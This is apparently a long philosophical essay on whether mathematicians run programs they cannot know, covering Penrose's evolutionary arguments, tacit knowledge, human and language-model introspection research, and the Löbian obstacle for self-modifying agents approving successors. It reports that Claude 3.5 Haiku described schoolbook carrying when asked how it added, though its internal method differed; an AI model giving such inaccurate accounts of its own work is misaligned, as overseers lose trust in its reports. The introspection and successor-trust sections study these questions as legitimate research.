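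An observer may be able to prove things about the mathematician that she cannot prove herself, as Boris proved the consistency of Anna's program from premises that Anna lacked. But being someone else is not enough, because a twin who could prove exactly the same sentences as the mathematician would also be unable to prove Con(W_7301).

### Putnam's extension to justified belief

The printout has so far covered only her mathematical proofs, so she could use scans and testimony to learn what she could not prove. Suppose the neuroscientist now brings a longer printout that he says describes all her good reasoning, including how she weighs scans and testimony. In *Reflexive reflections*, Putnam (1985) argued that nobody could be justified in believing that such a description of their own reasoning was correct and complete.

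Let P be the program on the thicker printout. Given a sentence and some evidence, P accepts the sentence, rejects it or never reaches a verdict. Gödel's method produces a sentence of arithmetic, called the Computational Liar, that is true if and only if there is no evidence on which P accepts it. Buechner sets out the argument as follows.

1. If P accepts the Computational Liar on some evidence, the sentence is false, and P has accepted a mathematical falsehood.
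2. If P rejects it, P is committed to the claim that P accepts it on some evidence. Either this claim is false, or it is true and step 1 applies. P has endorsed a falsehood in both cases.
3. So she is justified in taking P to describe good reasoning only if she is justified in believing that P never reaches a verdict on the Computational Liar.
4. Suppose that she is justified in taking P to be a correct and complete description of her good reasoning. By step 3, she is justified in believing that P never accepts the Computational Liar. But that is equivalent to the Computational Liar itself, so she is justified in accepting it.
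5. P covers everything she is justified in accepting, so P accepts the Computational Liar. This contradicts what she was justified in believing in step 4.

Putnam's argument also applies to a mind that settles for less than certainty, because, as he notes, one can replace "is justified" with "is more than 50% confirmed" throughout. If he is right, Shapiro's inductive evidence can identify the program that produces a mind's proofs, but no evidence can identify the one behind all its good reasoning.

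Buechner objects that the argument needs a definition of "justified" in the language of arithmetic, which nobody has provided. Hensel and Miłkowski (2014), in *Jeff Buechner, Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism*, a review of his earlier book on the subject, also report this as a central objection. It does not seem decisive, because the Computational Liar mentions only what P accepts, and arithmetic can describe the behaviour of any program. The link between P and justified belief comes from the neuroscientist's claim, which Putnam assumes in order to refute it.

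Buechner also argues that Putnam's conclusion undermines itself if it applies to every method of inquiry. No method could then establish its own consistency, so any method might be inconsistent, and nobody would be justified in believing anything, including Putnam's argument. Hensel and Miłkowski sum this up by saying that the proof succeeds if and only if it fails. But people can be justified in using a method that they cannot prove consistent, as mathematicians are when they rely on the standard axioms of set theory. Buechner himself says in the same paper that cognitive science should not have to provide mathematical certainty, since no other science has to.

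That remark suggests a better reply to Putnam, which is to reject step 3. Step 3 assumes that good reasoning never justifies accepting a mathematical falsehood, but inductive reasoning sometimes does. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every whole number n from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Someone who had checked the first 900 million cases would have had good evidence for the conjecture, but it is false, and the first counterexample is n = 906,150,257.

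The mathematician can therefore accept the thicker printout as an accurate description of her good reasoning, and expect that it will occasionally lead her to a well-supported falsehood. She then has no good reason to be sure that P never accepts the Computational Liar, so step 4 does not follow. Putnam's argument does show that she cannot be justified in believing both that P covers all her good reasoning and that P never leads her to accept a false sentence of mathematics.

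## Whether natural selection could produce an algorithm its owners cannot know

If human mathematicians run a program they cannot identify, the obvious candidate for its source is natural selection, together with whatever people learn during their lives. Penrose doubts that natural selection could have produced such a program. This is one of his main reasons for dismissing the possibility, which Gödel and Benacerraf left open, that mathematicians run one.

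### Penrose's argument

Penrose (1990) summarised his book *The Emperor's New Mind* in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which printed the summary with more than thirty replies. He says that anyone who takes the mind to be a computer must suppose that natural selection among algorithms produced people's ability to judge mathematical truth. He sees two difficulties with this explanation.

One difficulty is that random changes usually break a program. For example, a Turing machine with two instructions can print 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. If a copying error makes the first instruction lead to state 3 instead of state 2, the machine prints a single 0 and stops, because it has no instruction for state 3. Selection needs small changes that sometimes help, but Penrose expects almost every change to a program like this to make it useless.

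The other difficulty is that selection depends only on what an algorithm does, not on the idea behind it. Two algorithms might agree in every case an animal ever meets, even if only one is valid in general, and animals with either would do equally well. In a passage of the book that Hodgkin and Houston quote in their reply, Penrose says that selection on output alone would be not just inefficient but "totally unworkable".

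*Shadows of the Mind* also argues that natural selection would not have favoured the mathematical abilities that T, Penrose's imagined algorithm behind human mathematics, would need. T would have to go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, as people can. Penrose points out in his reply to critics that such questions "played no role in the selective processes" that shaped our remote ancestors. Seeing that set theory is consistent would not have helped them find food. Penrose accepts that mathematicians' brains evolved, but he thinks selection favoured a general ability to understand, which is useful for hunting and building as well as for mathematics. In his view this ability is not computational, so selection never had to produce T.

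### Mathematics as a by-product

Many of Penrose's critics agree with him that our ancestors gained nothing from advanced mathematics. The psychologist M.M. Taylor finds it "extraordinarily unlikely" that people evolved to prove theorems. An animal that sees stripes doesn't need to know whether they belong to a tiger, as long as it stays away from them. Taylor thinks mathematical thought grew out of this kind of ordinary thinking, which only has to be good enough.

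The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses chess to show how an algorithm could be very good at something it is not "for". Probably no practical algorithm is guaranteed to achieve checkmate. A chess program is guaranteed only to play legal moves, and it chooses good ones by fallible methods. Yet Dennett says you could safely bet your life that the best programs will always beat him. So an algorithm can explain why someone reliably achieves a result even if no practical algorithm guarantees it. Mathematicians might likewise run an algorithm "for trying to stay alive" which, through a long chain of by-products, turned out to be very good at recognising friends, food, good arguments and mathematical truths.

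Dennett describes a possibility and gives no evidence that it happened. But a trait can evolve without being useful. The philosopher Butterfield makes this point about consciousness, using the example of a polar bear's coat. The coat's weight doesn't help the bear, but it comes with the warmth.

The critics also answer the two difficulties about programs. The psychologist Robert Kentridge grants that a slightly faulty algorithm may be almost useless, but says that an imperfect template or a biased rule of thumb will still mostly work. A small change to one connection in a neural network, for example, usually changes its output only a little. The physiologist Hodgkin and the zoologist Houston point out that selection routinely works on outcomes alone. Genes carry the instructions, but an animal survives or dies because of its body and behaviour. The resulting rules can fail in unusual conditions,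 as when a herring gull prefers a wooden egg to its own. Engineers have also found good solutions to many kinds of problem using genetic algorithms, which copy, vary and select candidate solutions according to a score.

None of this explains why an ability that evolved on small practical problems should give correct results in set theory. Penrose's two algorithms, which agree in every ordinary case but differ elsewhere, pose a real difficulty. Part of the answer is that a restricted ability is often more complicated than an unrestricted one. A method of addition that works up to 1,000 and then fails needs an extra instruction to make it fail. Similarly, someone who can reason "if it rained, the river is high; it rained; so the river is high" can follow an argument of the same form about infinite sets.

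This makes it plausible that an evolved ability would extend far, but not that it would be error-free. Dennett says only that the evolved algorithm would be "superb (but not foolproof)". His reply therefore defends the view that the mind is a machine better than it defends Benacerraf's picture, because Benacerraf's derivation requires a mathematician who proves only truths.

Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their errors, and asks how they could recognise and approach a standard beyond computation if they were themselves computational. But a program can keep getting closer to such a standard as long as it runs. The trial-and-error program described earlier eventually holds the right view about the consistency of each formal system, even though no program can list all and only the true consistency sentences.

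Some critics also think that Penrose overestimates what selection has to explain. He thinks people can see that set theory is consistent, but the logician George Boolos doubts that anyone does. Boolos describes a real case in which a set theorist was sent a supposed proof that a strong theory of sets, one he liked, was inconsistent. He found the error on about page 39. He may have been fairly confident beforehand that there was an error, but Boolos says he did not know it. The logician Martin Davis adds that confidence in the standard axioms developed slowly, over almost a century, and that insight did not prevent Frege, Church and Quine from proposing systems that turned out to be inconsistent. If Boolos and Davis are right, people need only learn from experience which axioms to trust, and an ability to learn from experience would have been useful to any of our ancestors.

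Usefulness is also a problem for Penrose's own account. If human understanding surpasses every program, selection could have favoured this only if it helped people more than a program in the brain would have. Penrose suggests that it did, because consciousness lets an animal judge non-algorithmically how to behave. But he says the most decisive reason to believe in such judgements comes from mathematics, and he thinks our ancestors had nothing to gain from mathematics. The part of understanding that goes beyond computation may therefore be a by-product, just as T would be.

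### Skills that people cannot describe

Penrose also objects that an unknowable algorithm conflicts with the nature of mathematics. He says mathematicians don't submit to obscure rules, since they can in principle reduce each step of an argument to something simple and obvious. Butterfield replies that a program too complex to survey is compatible with "mathematics' rigourous standards of proof". The standards apply to the steps a mathematician writes down. The program would produce both those steps and her sense that each one is obvious.

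People have many abilities of this kind. They can see how far away a cup is without knowing how their brains work it out from the images in their two eyes. Grammar is another example. The linguist Thomas Roeper contrasts two kinds of question, which these examples illustrate:

- What did Anna say she hoped Boris would persuade Carl to ask his sister to buy?
- What did you see the man that ate?

English speakers accept the first, although it is long, and immediately reject the second. They are following a rule that hardly any of them could state, which is roughly that a question word can't come from inside a clause like "that ate …".

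Penrose could answer that mathematicians must justify their theorems in a way that speakers don't have to justify their grammar. This difference is important, but a mathematician can explain why each line of a proof follows from earlier ones only until she reaches steps so simple that she has nothing further to add. She may be as unaware of what makes her accept those steps as most speakers are of the rule about questions.

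Reading is an even better comparison, because selection can't have produced a mechanism for it. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people could not read until the last two centuries. When we read, our eyes move in jumps and take in information during the pauses, and even fluent readers process very fine details of the print. The psychologist Keith Stanovich gives an expert reader's description, in which the eyes flow smoothly across the page and the brain skips most of the visual detail, and explains that it is "wrong from start to finish". So the brain can acquire an intricate mechanism, which its owner misdescribes, for a task that played no part in human evolution. Penrose's argument about subject matter would seem to rule this out unless reading, too, depends on something beyond computation.

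Reading also shows how much culture can contribute. Children learn it from other people, who spent thousands of years developing scripts. The psychologist Alan Garnham similarly thinks mathematicians agree largely because of their training, and mentions that Srinivasa Ramanujan made errors in his early work despite his prodigious talent. Hodgkin and Houston think a shared body of theory allows mathematicians to separate correct insights from mistakes. They note that Niels Henrik Abel and Évariste Galois each once believed they had solved the general equation of the fifth degree, which has no solution of the kind they were looking for. On this view, selection didn't have to give anyone reliable mathematical judgement, only the ability to learn a method, criticise others and remember the result.

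Culture may also make hidden principles explicit. The computer scientist Don Perlis suggests that mathematicians relied unconsciously on something like the standard axioms of set theory before Ernst Zermelo and Abraham Fraenkel wrote them down. Penrose could use this example too, because most mathematicians came to accept the axioms once they saw them. The example shows that people can use principles they can't yet state, but it doesn't show that they use any they could never recognise.

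### From number sense to proof

Psychologists have looked for the evolutionary origins of mathematics in animals and in people who have few number words. In an experiment reported in 1998, Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace trained two rhesus monkeys to touch pictures of one, two, three and four objects in ascending order. They varied the size, shape and colour of the objects so that the monkeys could not rely on these instead of number. They then showed the monkeys pairs of pictures with between five and nine objects, without rewarding correct answers. Both monkeys tended to touch the smaller number first.

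In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues described a study comparing ten French speakers with 55 speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language without words for exact numbers above five. The Mundurukú speakers could tell which of two clouds of 20 to 80 dots had more dots, and could judge roughly how many dots two clouds would make together. In another task, some dots went into a can, some came out, and participants had to say how many were left. Although the answer was never more than two, the Mundurukú speakers made many more mistakes when more than four or five dots had gone in. The French speakers did much better.

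The two studies suggest that people share a rough sense of quantity with other primates, and that exact arithmetic with larger numbers depends on something people learn, probably counting words. This supports the critics' account of how mathematics began. But proof requires much more. Euclid showed that there is no largest prime number by multiplying some primes together and adding 1. With the primes up to 13, this gives 30,031, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. A rough sense of quantity can't distinguish 30,031 from 30,030, let alone establish a statement about all numbers. People also needed language, general reasoning and a tradition of asking for reasons to get from number sense to Euclid's proof. The experiments don't show whether a program could account for those.

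### Machines trained to prove theorems

Penrose's second difficulty, about selecting on output alone, has since become easier to test. AI developers train neural networks by a process that involves no understanding. It repeatedly adjusts the network's stored numbers to make successful outputs more likely.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, is an early example. It combined a language model (a network already trained on a large amount of text) with a search for proofs in Lean. During training it tried to prove or disprove millions of mathematical statements. Lean checked each attempt by fixed rules, and the network was adjusted using the successful proofs. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean. These included the hardest, which only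 five contestants solved. Some solutions took the system up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

Such systems have gone much further since then. In November 2026, Alpöge worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Williams reported the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities verified it. Nobody can fully follow how a network like Claude arrives at its suggestions.

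A process without understanding can therefore produce a system that proves hard theorems by methods nobody can follow in full. AlphaProof's training was guided only by whether a proof passed the check, not by the idea behind it, which is what Penrose had called unworkable. However, training is more efficient than natural selection in that it calculates, for each stored number, whether increasing or decreasing it would make a successful output more likely. Mutations aren't guided this way, so AlphaProof doesn't show that natural selection could have produced the same ability in the time available.

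Penrose could also say that the understanding came from people. Language models learn from human writing, including a great deal of mathematics, and AlphaProof practised on problems that people had written. He made a similar argument against a critic who imagined a computer with a stored answer to every question, replying that whoever compiled the correct answers would need the understanding that the computer lacked. But the Olympiad problems that AlphaProof solved were new, and no store of human answers contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so these systems do more than look things up. The objection still has force on the question of how mathematical understanding began. Students today also learn from earlier mathematicians, but the first mathematicians had nobody to learn from, and no trained system has had to start without human mathematics.

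AlphaProof's training also had a different target, because it rewarded proofs and human evolution did not. A closer comparison is a system that learned some mathematics while being trained for something else. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. After seeing a few worked examples, it correctly answered every two-digit addition problem in a test and 80% of the three-digit ones. A search of the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. Text prediction had produced some arithmetic as a by-product, but the model got only about 9% of five-digit additions right, a decline Penrose might have expected. This is weak evidence about evolution, because the training text contained plenty of arithmetic and predicting it correctly was part of the target.

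Finding a proof is different from deciding whether to accept it, and McDermott accused Penrose in 1990 of confusing the two. He argued that mathematicians could agree about which proofs are correct even if each of them searched for proofs with a different collection of tricks that sometimes work. Similarly, in a system that works with Lean, the network's search is obscure, but the rules for accepting a proof are short enough for people to study. But in T, acceptance itself would have to be obscure, because people could never recognise as sound a complete set of rules for what they accept. Success at finding proofs that Lean accepts therefore doesn't show whether training or evolution could produce a sound algorithm of that kind.

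## What people and language models can report about their own workings

A person may not know her own program because she is unaware of most of what her brain does. This is separate from the limit set by Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which restrict what an idealised mathematician can prove about her program even after she has read all of it. Real people haven't read their programs, and when they explain how they reached a decision, they sometimes describe something that didn't happen. Psychologists have studied such mistakes for decades, and AI researchers now run similar experiments on language models.

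### Rules that speakers follow but cannot state

To make a plural, English speakers add an s sound to "cat", a z sound to "dog" and an extra syllable to "horse". Few could say what determines which ending they use. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed young children a drawing of an imaginary creature, told them it was a wug, and then showed them two. Most of the children called them "wugs", with a z. They couldn't have memorised the plural of a made-up word, so they must have been applying a rule. The rule is roughly that a word ending in a hissing or buzzing sound, like "bus" or "rose", gets the extra syllable. Other words get a z if their last sound makes the throat vibrate and an s if it doesn't.

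Linguists call this kind of knowledge tacit. They study it by asking speakers whether words and sentences sound right and working out which rules would explain the answers. Once a linguist has stated the plural rule, a speaker can put a hand on her throat, try a few words and agree that she follows it. The incompleteness theorems don't rule this out, because she can know one rule of her pronunciation without knowing which program produces her mathematics.

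According to Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, much else in the mind is hidden in this way, including what goes on in perception and in learning to move. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, give an example involving memory, which they borrow from the psychologist George Miller. Most people can give their mother's maiden name at once, but when asked how they found it, they can only reply that it just came to them.

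### Explaining one's own choices

People answer much more fluently when asked why they took a job or why they like a friend. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that these answers don't come from observing the mind at work either. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

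Another experiment suggests where such explanations come from. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. The researchers cut a passage about the baby's messy crib from some copies, which made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage thought it had made the extract more moving, and students who saw it only afterwards predicted much the same. Having read the passage as part of the extract did not make students any better at judging its effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general ideas about what causes what. These answers are right when the real cause is also a plausible one.

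The stocking experiment has weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. People may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and position may have been only part of the cause. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision, when introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding. A shopper might feel each pair in turn, choose the last because it seemed softest, and report this correctly without knowing why it seemed softest. This is a fair defence of introspection, but she still wouldn't know which program she is running, because whatever made the last pair seem softest is part of that program.

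Later experiments on what psychologists call choice blindness avoid some of these problems. In experiments reported by Johansson, Hall and colleagues in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People missed most of the swaps and gave reasons anyway. Some mentioned a detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had, so it can't have been the reason for their choice.

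### Carruthers on self-interpretation

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people learn about their own thoughts much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting evidence. They have more evidence about themselves, because they can also draw on their feelings, mental images and inner speech. But he thinks they never observe their judgements and decisions directly. The interpretation is so quick and effortless that it feels like observation.

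Some evidence comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In one test, researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right half of a patient's brain. The left half, which controls speech, did not receive the word. The patient got up, and when the researchers asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. He seems to have interpreted his own behaviour as an onlooker might, and he gave no sign that he was guessing.

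Such cases show that people sometimes interpret themselves while believing that they are observing. Carruthers claims that people always do this, which the cases don't show. Someone silently planning a dinner seems to know what she is planning without working it out from clues. Carruthers would answer that her inner words and pictures are the clues. On either view, introspection gives a mathematician an account of herself in everyday terms, such as "I noticed that the two cases were alike", and she couldn't reconstruct a program from that.

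### How a language model adds two numbers

The developers of a language model have its complete program, including every number stored in the network, but they usually can't tell from these numbers how the model arrives at a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute network from more interpretable parts, each responding to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They used it to form hypotheses about the steps in the original network, and could test these hypotheses by altering the original and seeing how its output changed.

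The network works along parallel routes. One route estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The network combines the two results to get 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

The researchers say the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method of adding developed during training without any such explanation. Like the answers of Nisbett and Wilson's participants, the model's answer is plausible, and anyone familiar with addition could have given it.

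### Comparing a model with an outsider

A hungry person knows she is hungry by feeling it, while other people have to infer it from her face or from what she tells them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mind that nobody else has. An accurate self-report isn't enough to show that a model has such access. For example, a model can correctly identify its temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, but it does so from clues in the text it has just written, which anyone else could also use.

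In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a language model to predict its own behaviour in imagined situations, such as whether its answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and asked it for the same predictions. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it was using information its behaviour didn't reveal.

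But models did badly at predicting some properties of their longer answers, and they were no better than outsiders at predicting whether a hint would sway them. The researchers suggest that a model may predict itself by working out the answer it would give and then describing it, which is feasible only for short answers. A person can similarly predict whether she would laugh at a joke by imagining that she hears it, without knowing how her sense of humour works.

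Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no sign of privileged access in 21 openly available models tested on grammar and word prediction. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, which gives researchers a direct measure of its grammatical knowledge. When they also asked each model whether sentences were grammatical, its answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of another, very similar model. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models did have privileged access to their own tendencies on a new set of tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reviews this research and concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

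### Planting a concept inside a model

Another kind of experiment changes a model's internal state and tests whether its answers reflect the change. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first published in October 2025), Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations that a word such as "dust" produces and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, which introduced the concept without changing the text. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a "thought" in this way and included a question about whether the model detected one.

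Lindsey tried 50 words and counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply pushing it towards "yes". In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

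Researchers disagree about what the successes show. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added trials that left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. They may have detected only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could pass the original test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some number in the network is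 unusually large.

Detecting a disturbance may also be easier than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. The fully trained base model was right 89.6% of the time, and a simple statistical classifier that read its activations was right 99.1% of the time. Early in training, the classifier scored 98.3%, while the model's answers were no better than chance. The classifier did much better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights. The disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to detect, so a model that correctly locates it may have little access to the rest of its processing.

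The results for the half-trained model also show that a network can contain information about its own state that its answers don't reflect. Researchers have found ways to get more of this information into the answers. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Uzay Macar and colleagues studied an open model that detected 10.8% of injected concepts. Suppressing a pattern of activations associated with refusing requests raised detection to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%. In another test, adding a single trained list of numbers to the network raised detection by 75 percentage points, even for concepts outside the training set, with no meaningful increase in false alarms. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training can teach a model to give correct reports without using the internal signal being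 reported. Changing the signal during training, so that the correct report changes with it, fixes this.

Anthropic has also found a division inside Claude that resembles the one in people. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that a small collection of internal patterns, each linked to a word, corresponds to what Claude says when asked what it is thinking about. Claude is less able to report the rest of its processing.

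In the latest assessment, *LLM Introspection* (4 December 2026), Derek Shiller of Eleos AI, a research organisation that studies AI welfare, repeated a year's injection experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the findings "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. For example, models learn to deny having mental states, which affects their answers whatever they detect. Shiller adds that outsiders can't directly test the most promising models, because only the companies that made them have access to their activations.

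### What better instruments can change

Claude's users and developers couldn't see how it added numbers, and Claude's own explanation was wrong. But now that researchers have described the method, anyone can see why it works. Two different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so at most one of them can be less than 5 away from the estimate. If the estimate is always that close to the correct sum and the last digit is right, the answer must be right. Researchers could check both conditions for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99.

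Similarly, speakers who couldn't state the plural rule can recognise it once a linguist has stated it. Such practical ignorance comes in degrees and shrinks as instruments improve. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and better tools could raise that share. Researchers can make faster progress with language models than with people because, as Singh and colleagues note, a model's internal computations are fully observable.

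Gödel's theorems set a limit on proof, so better instruments do not remove it. A perfect brain scan could make a mathematician almost certain which program she was running, but it would not help her prove it.

Each kind of ignorance can occur without the other. Alexander's machine knows its own code but cannot prove that everything it knows is true. The children in Berko's experiment didn't know their rule for plurals, though no theorem prevented them from learning it. Experiments on stockings or injected concepts therefore don't support Benacerraf's conclusion, and his conclusion doesn't imply that people are bad at explaining their choices.

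The experiments bear on Penrose's belief that mathematicians are doing what they think they are doing. People can sincerely describe a process that didn't take place, so a mathematician's impression that she reached a theorem by clear and obvious steps is weak evidence about how her brain found it. Penrose could reply that the hidden methods in these examples are acceptable once stated, as he would expect the methods behind mathematics to be. That may be so, but Gödel pointed out that someone can find each principle evident on reaching it and still be unable to prove that all of them are true.

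## What an AI system can prove about its own code

An AI system can have an exact copy of its own program, which no mathematician has ever had. Its engineers can store the source code where the system can read it. If the system contains a neural network, they can add its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The copy is a transparent name in Benacerraf's sense. The system can then look up which program it runs, though it still depends on its engineers to have stored the right file.

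An AI system can have its own code and still be unable to prove that the code is trustworthy. Suppose engineers build a system to prove theorems, and everything it can prove forms a consistent formal system T that contains Peano arithmetic. The system can use its code to write down Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, but it can't prove Con(T). It also can't prove in general that a statement is true if T proves it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes from Löb's theorem that a proof system can prove this about a particular statement only when it can already prove the statement itself.

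The system may still be able to prove a lot about its code, for example that the program never overwrites a certain file, or that it prints a sentence only after deriving it by T's rules. Proving that the program applies the rules correctly is useful because programmers make mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the rules themselves ever lead to 0 = 1.

### The Löbian obstacle

This gap becomes a practical problem when a system has to approve another system that reasons in the same way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle. They considered an agent that rewrites its own code or builds a successor only if it can prove that the result will be safe. The agent can't check each of the successor's future actions, because the successor will meet situations that the agent can't foresee. It has to argue that the successor's actions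 will be safe because the successor will act only on proofs of safety. This argument assumes that whatever the successor proves is true, which the agent can't prove in general if both use T.

James Payor's 2025 post *Working through a small tiling result* reduces the problem to a program that answers two kinds of question. It is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or, given the code of a program Y, whether it accepts Y as its successor. The designer wants this program and every later program in the chain of successors to accept the chocolate. Call a program good if every chain of accepted successors that starts with it contains only programs that accept the chocolate. A good program therefore accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors.

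An obvious design is a program B that always accepts the chocolate and accepts Y if T proves that Y is good. This design runs into a problem when someone offers B an exact copy of itself.

1. B accepts the copy only if T proves that B is good.
2. B accepts exactly the successors that T proves to be good. So T would have to prove that every program it proves to be good really is good.
3. Let R be a program that refuses the chocolate. As a special case, T would prove "if T proves that R is good, then R is good".
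4. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that R is good. But T can also prove that R refuses the chocolate, so T would be inconsistent.

If T is consistent, B therefore rejects its own copy, even though nothing is wrong with the copy. Anyone who trusts T can see that B is good, because B accepts only programs that T has proved to be good. B could reach the same conclusion if it had the premise that T can be trusted.

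### Weaker successors and fixed parts

An agent can avoid the obstacle by giving each successor a weaker formal system. An agent that uses third-order arithmetic can prove that every theorem of second-order arithmetic is true, so it can approve a successor that uses second-order arithmetic. That successor can approve one that uses Peano arithmetic, and so on. But a designer who wants a hundred generations has to start at least a hundred levels up, and each generation can prove less than the one before, while people usually want a self-improving machine to be able to prove more.

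Payor works through a different remedy, which others had suggested more than a decade earlier. A program is called certified if it accepts the chocolate and T proves, of every successor it accepts, that the successor is certified. This definition refers to itself, but only inside "T proves", so Gödel's method can construct it. Let C be a program that accepts the chocolate and accepts Y if T proves that Y is certified. To show that C is certified, T has to prove that whenever C accepts Y, T proves that Y is certified. This is C's rule for accepting successors, so the proof is trivial and C accepts its own copy.

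B would have needed to show in advance that all future proofs are trustworthy, whereas C only needs a proof to exist for each successor when it comes along. Artemov's case-by-case proof of consistency works the same way and has the same limitation. The inference from "C is certified" to "C's descendants will accept the chocolate" holds only if T's proofs are trustworthy. The designers may believe that they are, but T can't prove it.

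The remedy is also fragile. Suppose a program D accepts Y if T proves *that T proves* that Y is certified. If T is sound, D is as safe as C, but C still rejects it. To accept D, C would need T to prove that whenever T proves that T proves that a program is certified, T also proves that the program is certified. If T proved this for the chocolate-refusing R, then by Löb's theorem T would prove its own inconsistency, which no sound system does.

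Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests, more practically, that the second agent should only think and leave the acting to the first. The first agent can then examine each recommendation as it arrives instead of approving them all beforehand. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean leaving certain parts of its code unchanged. The machine could improve how it searches for proofs, for example, but not the program that checks them. This restriction seems reasonable, though the machine could never replace its axioms with better ones.

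*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) avoids the obstacle by limiting what agents know about themselves. Löb's theorem requires that a system which proves something can also prove that it has proved it. In these logics, an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. That is plausible for people, who sometimes doubt a name they have remembered correctly. This approach doesn't help a program that relies on formal proofs, because a proof is a finite text that any system with enough arithmetic can check.

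### Probabilities in place of proofs

Engineers usually accept a small enough risk rather than demand proof that a machine is safe. A reader of Payor's post suggested that a chain of successors could do the same. If the chance of failure is 1% for the first successor and halves for each one after that, the total risk stays below 2% however long the chain becomes. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removes an obstacle, but a machine still needs some reason to trust its own probabilities.

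*Logical Induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, gives part of a reason. It describes a program that assigns a probability to every mathematical sentence and revises the probabilities each day as it proves more theorems. One can think of each probability as a price, so that a ticket that pays $1 if a sentence is true costs 60 cents when the sentence's probability is 60%. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

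Self-trust follows from this requirement. Suppose the price of some easily recognised kind of sentence repeatedly rose from 60 cents to 90. A trader could keep buying at 60 and selling at 90, and profit without limit, so in the long run the program can't make this mistake. If it learns today that it will give a sentence a probability of 90% next year, it assigns about 90% now, without waiting to see the reasons.

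Such a program also becomes confident that no proof in T below a certain length leads to a contradiction, and that length can grow over time. But if T is sound, the probability the program assigns to Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

The guarantees hold only in the long run. Demski and colleagues note that the program's early probabilities can be almost anything, because it has had little time to compute. Payor adds that the probabilities can be badly wrong on finitely many occasions, and an important decision about safety could come on one of those occasions. The program is also far too slow for practical use.

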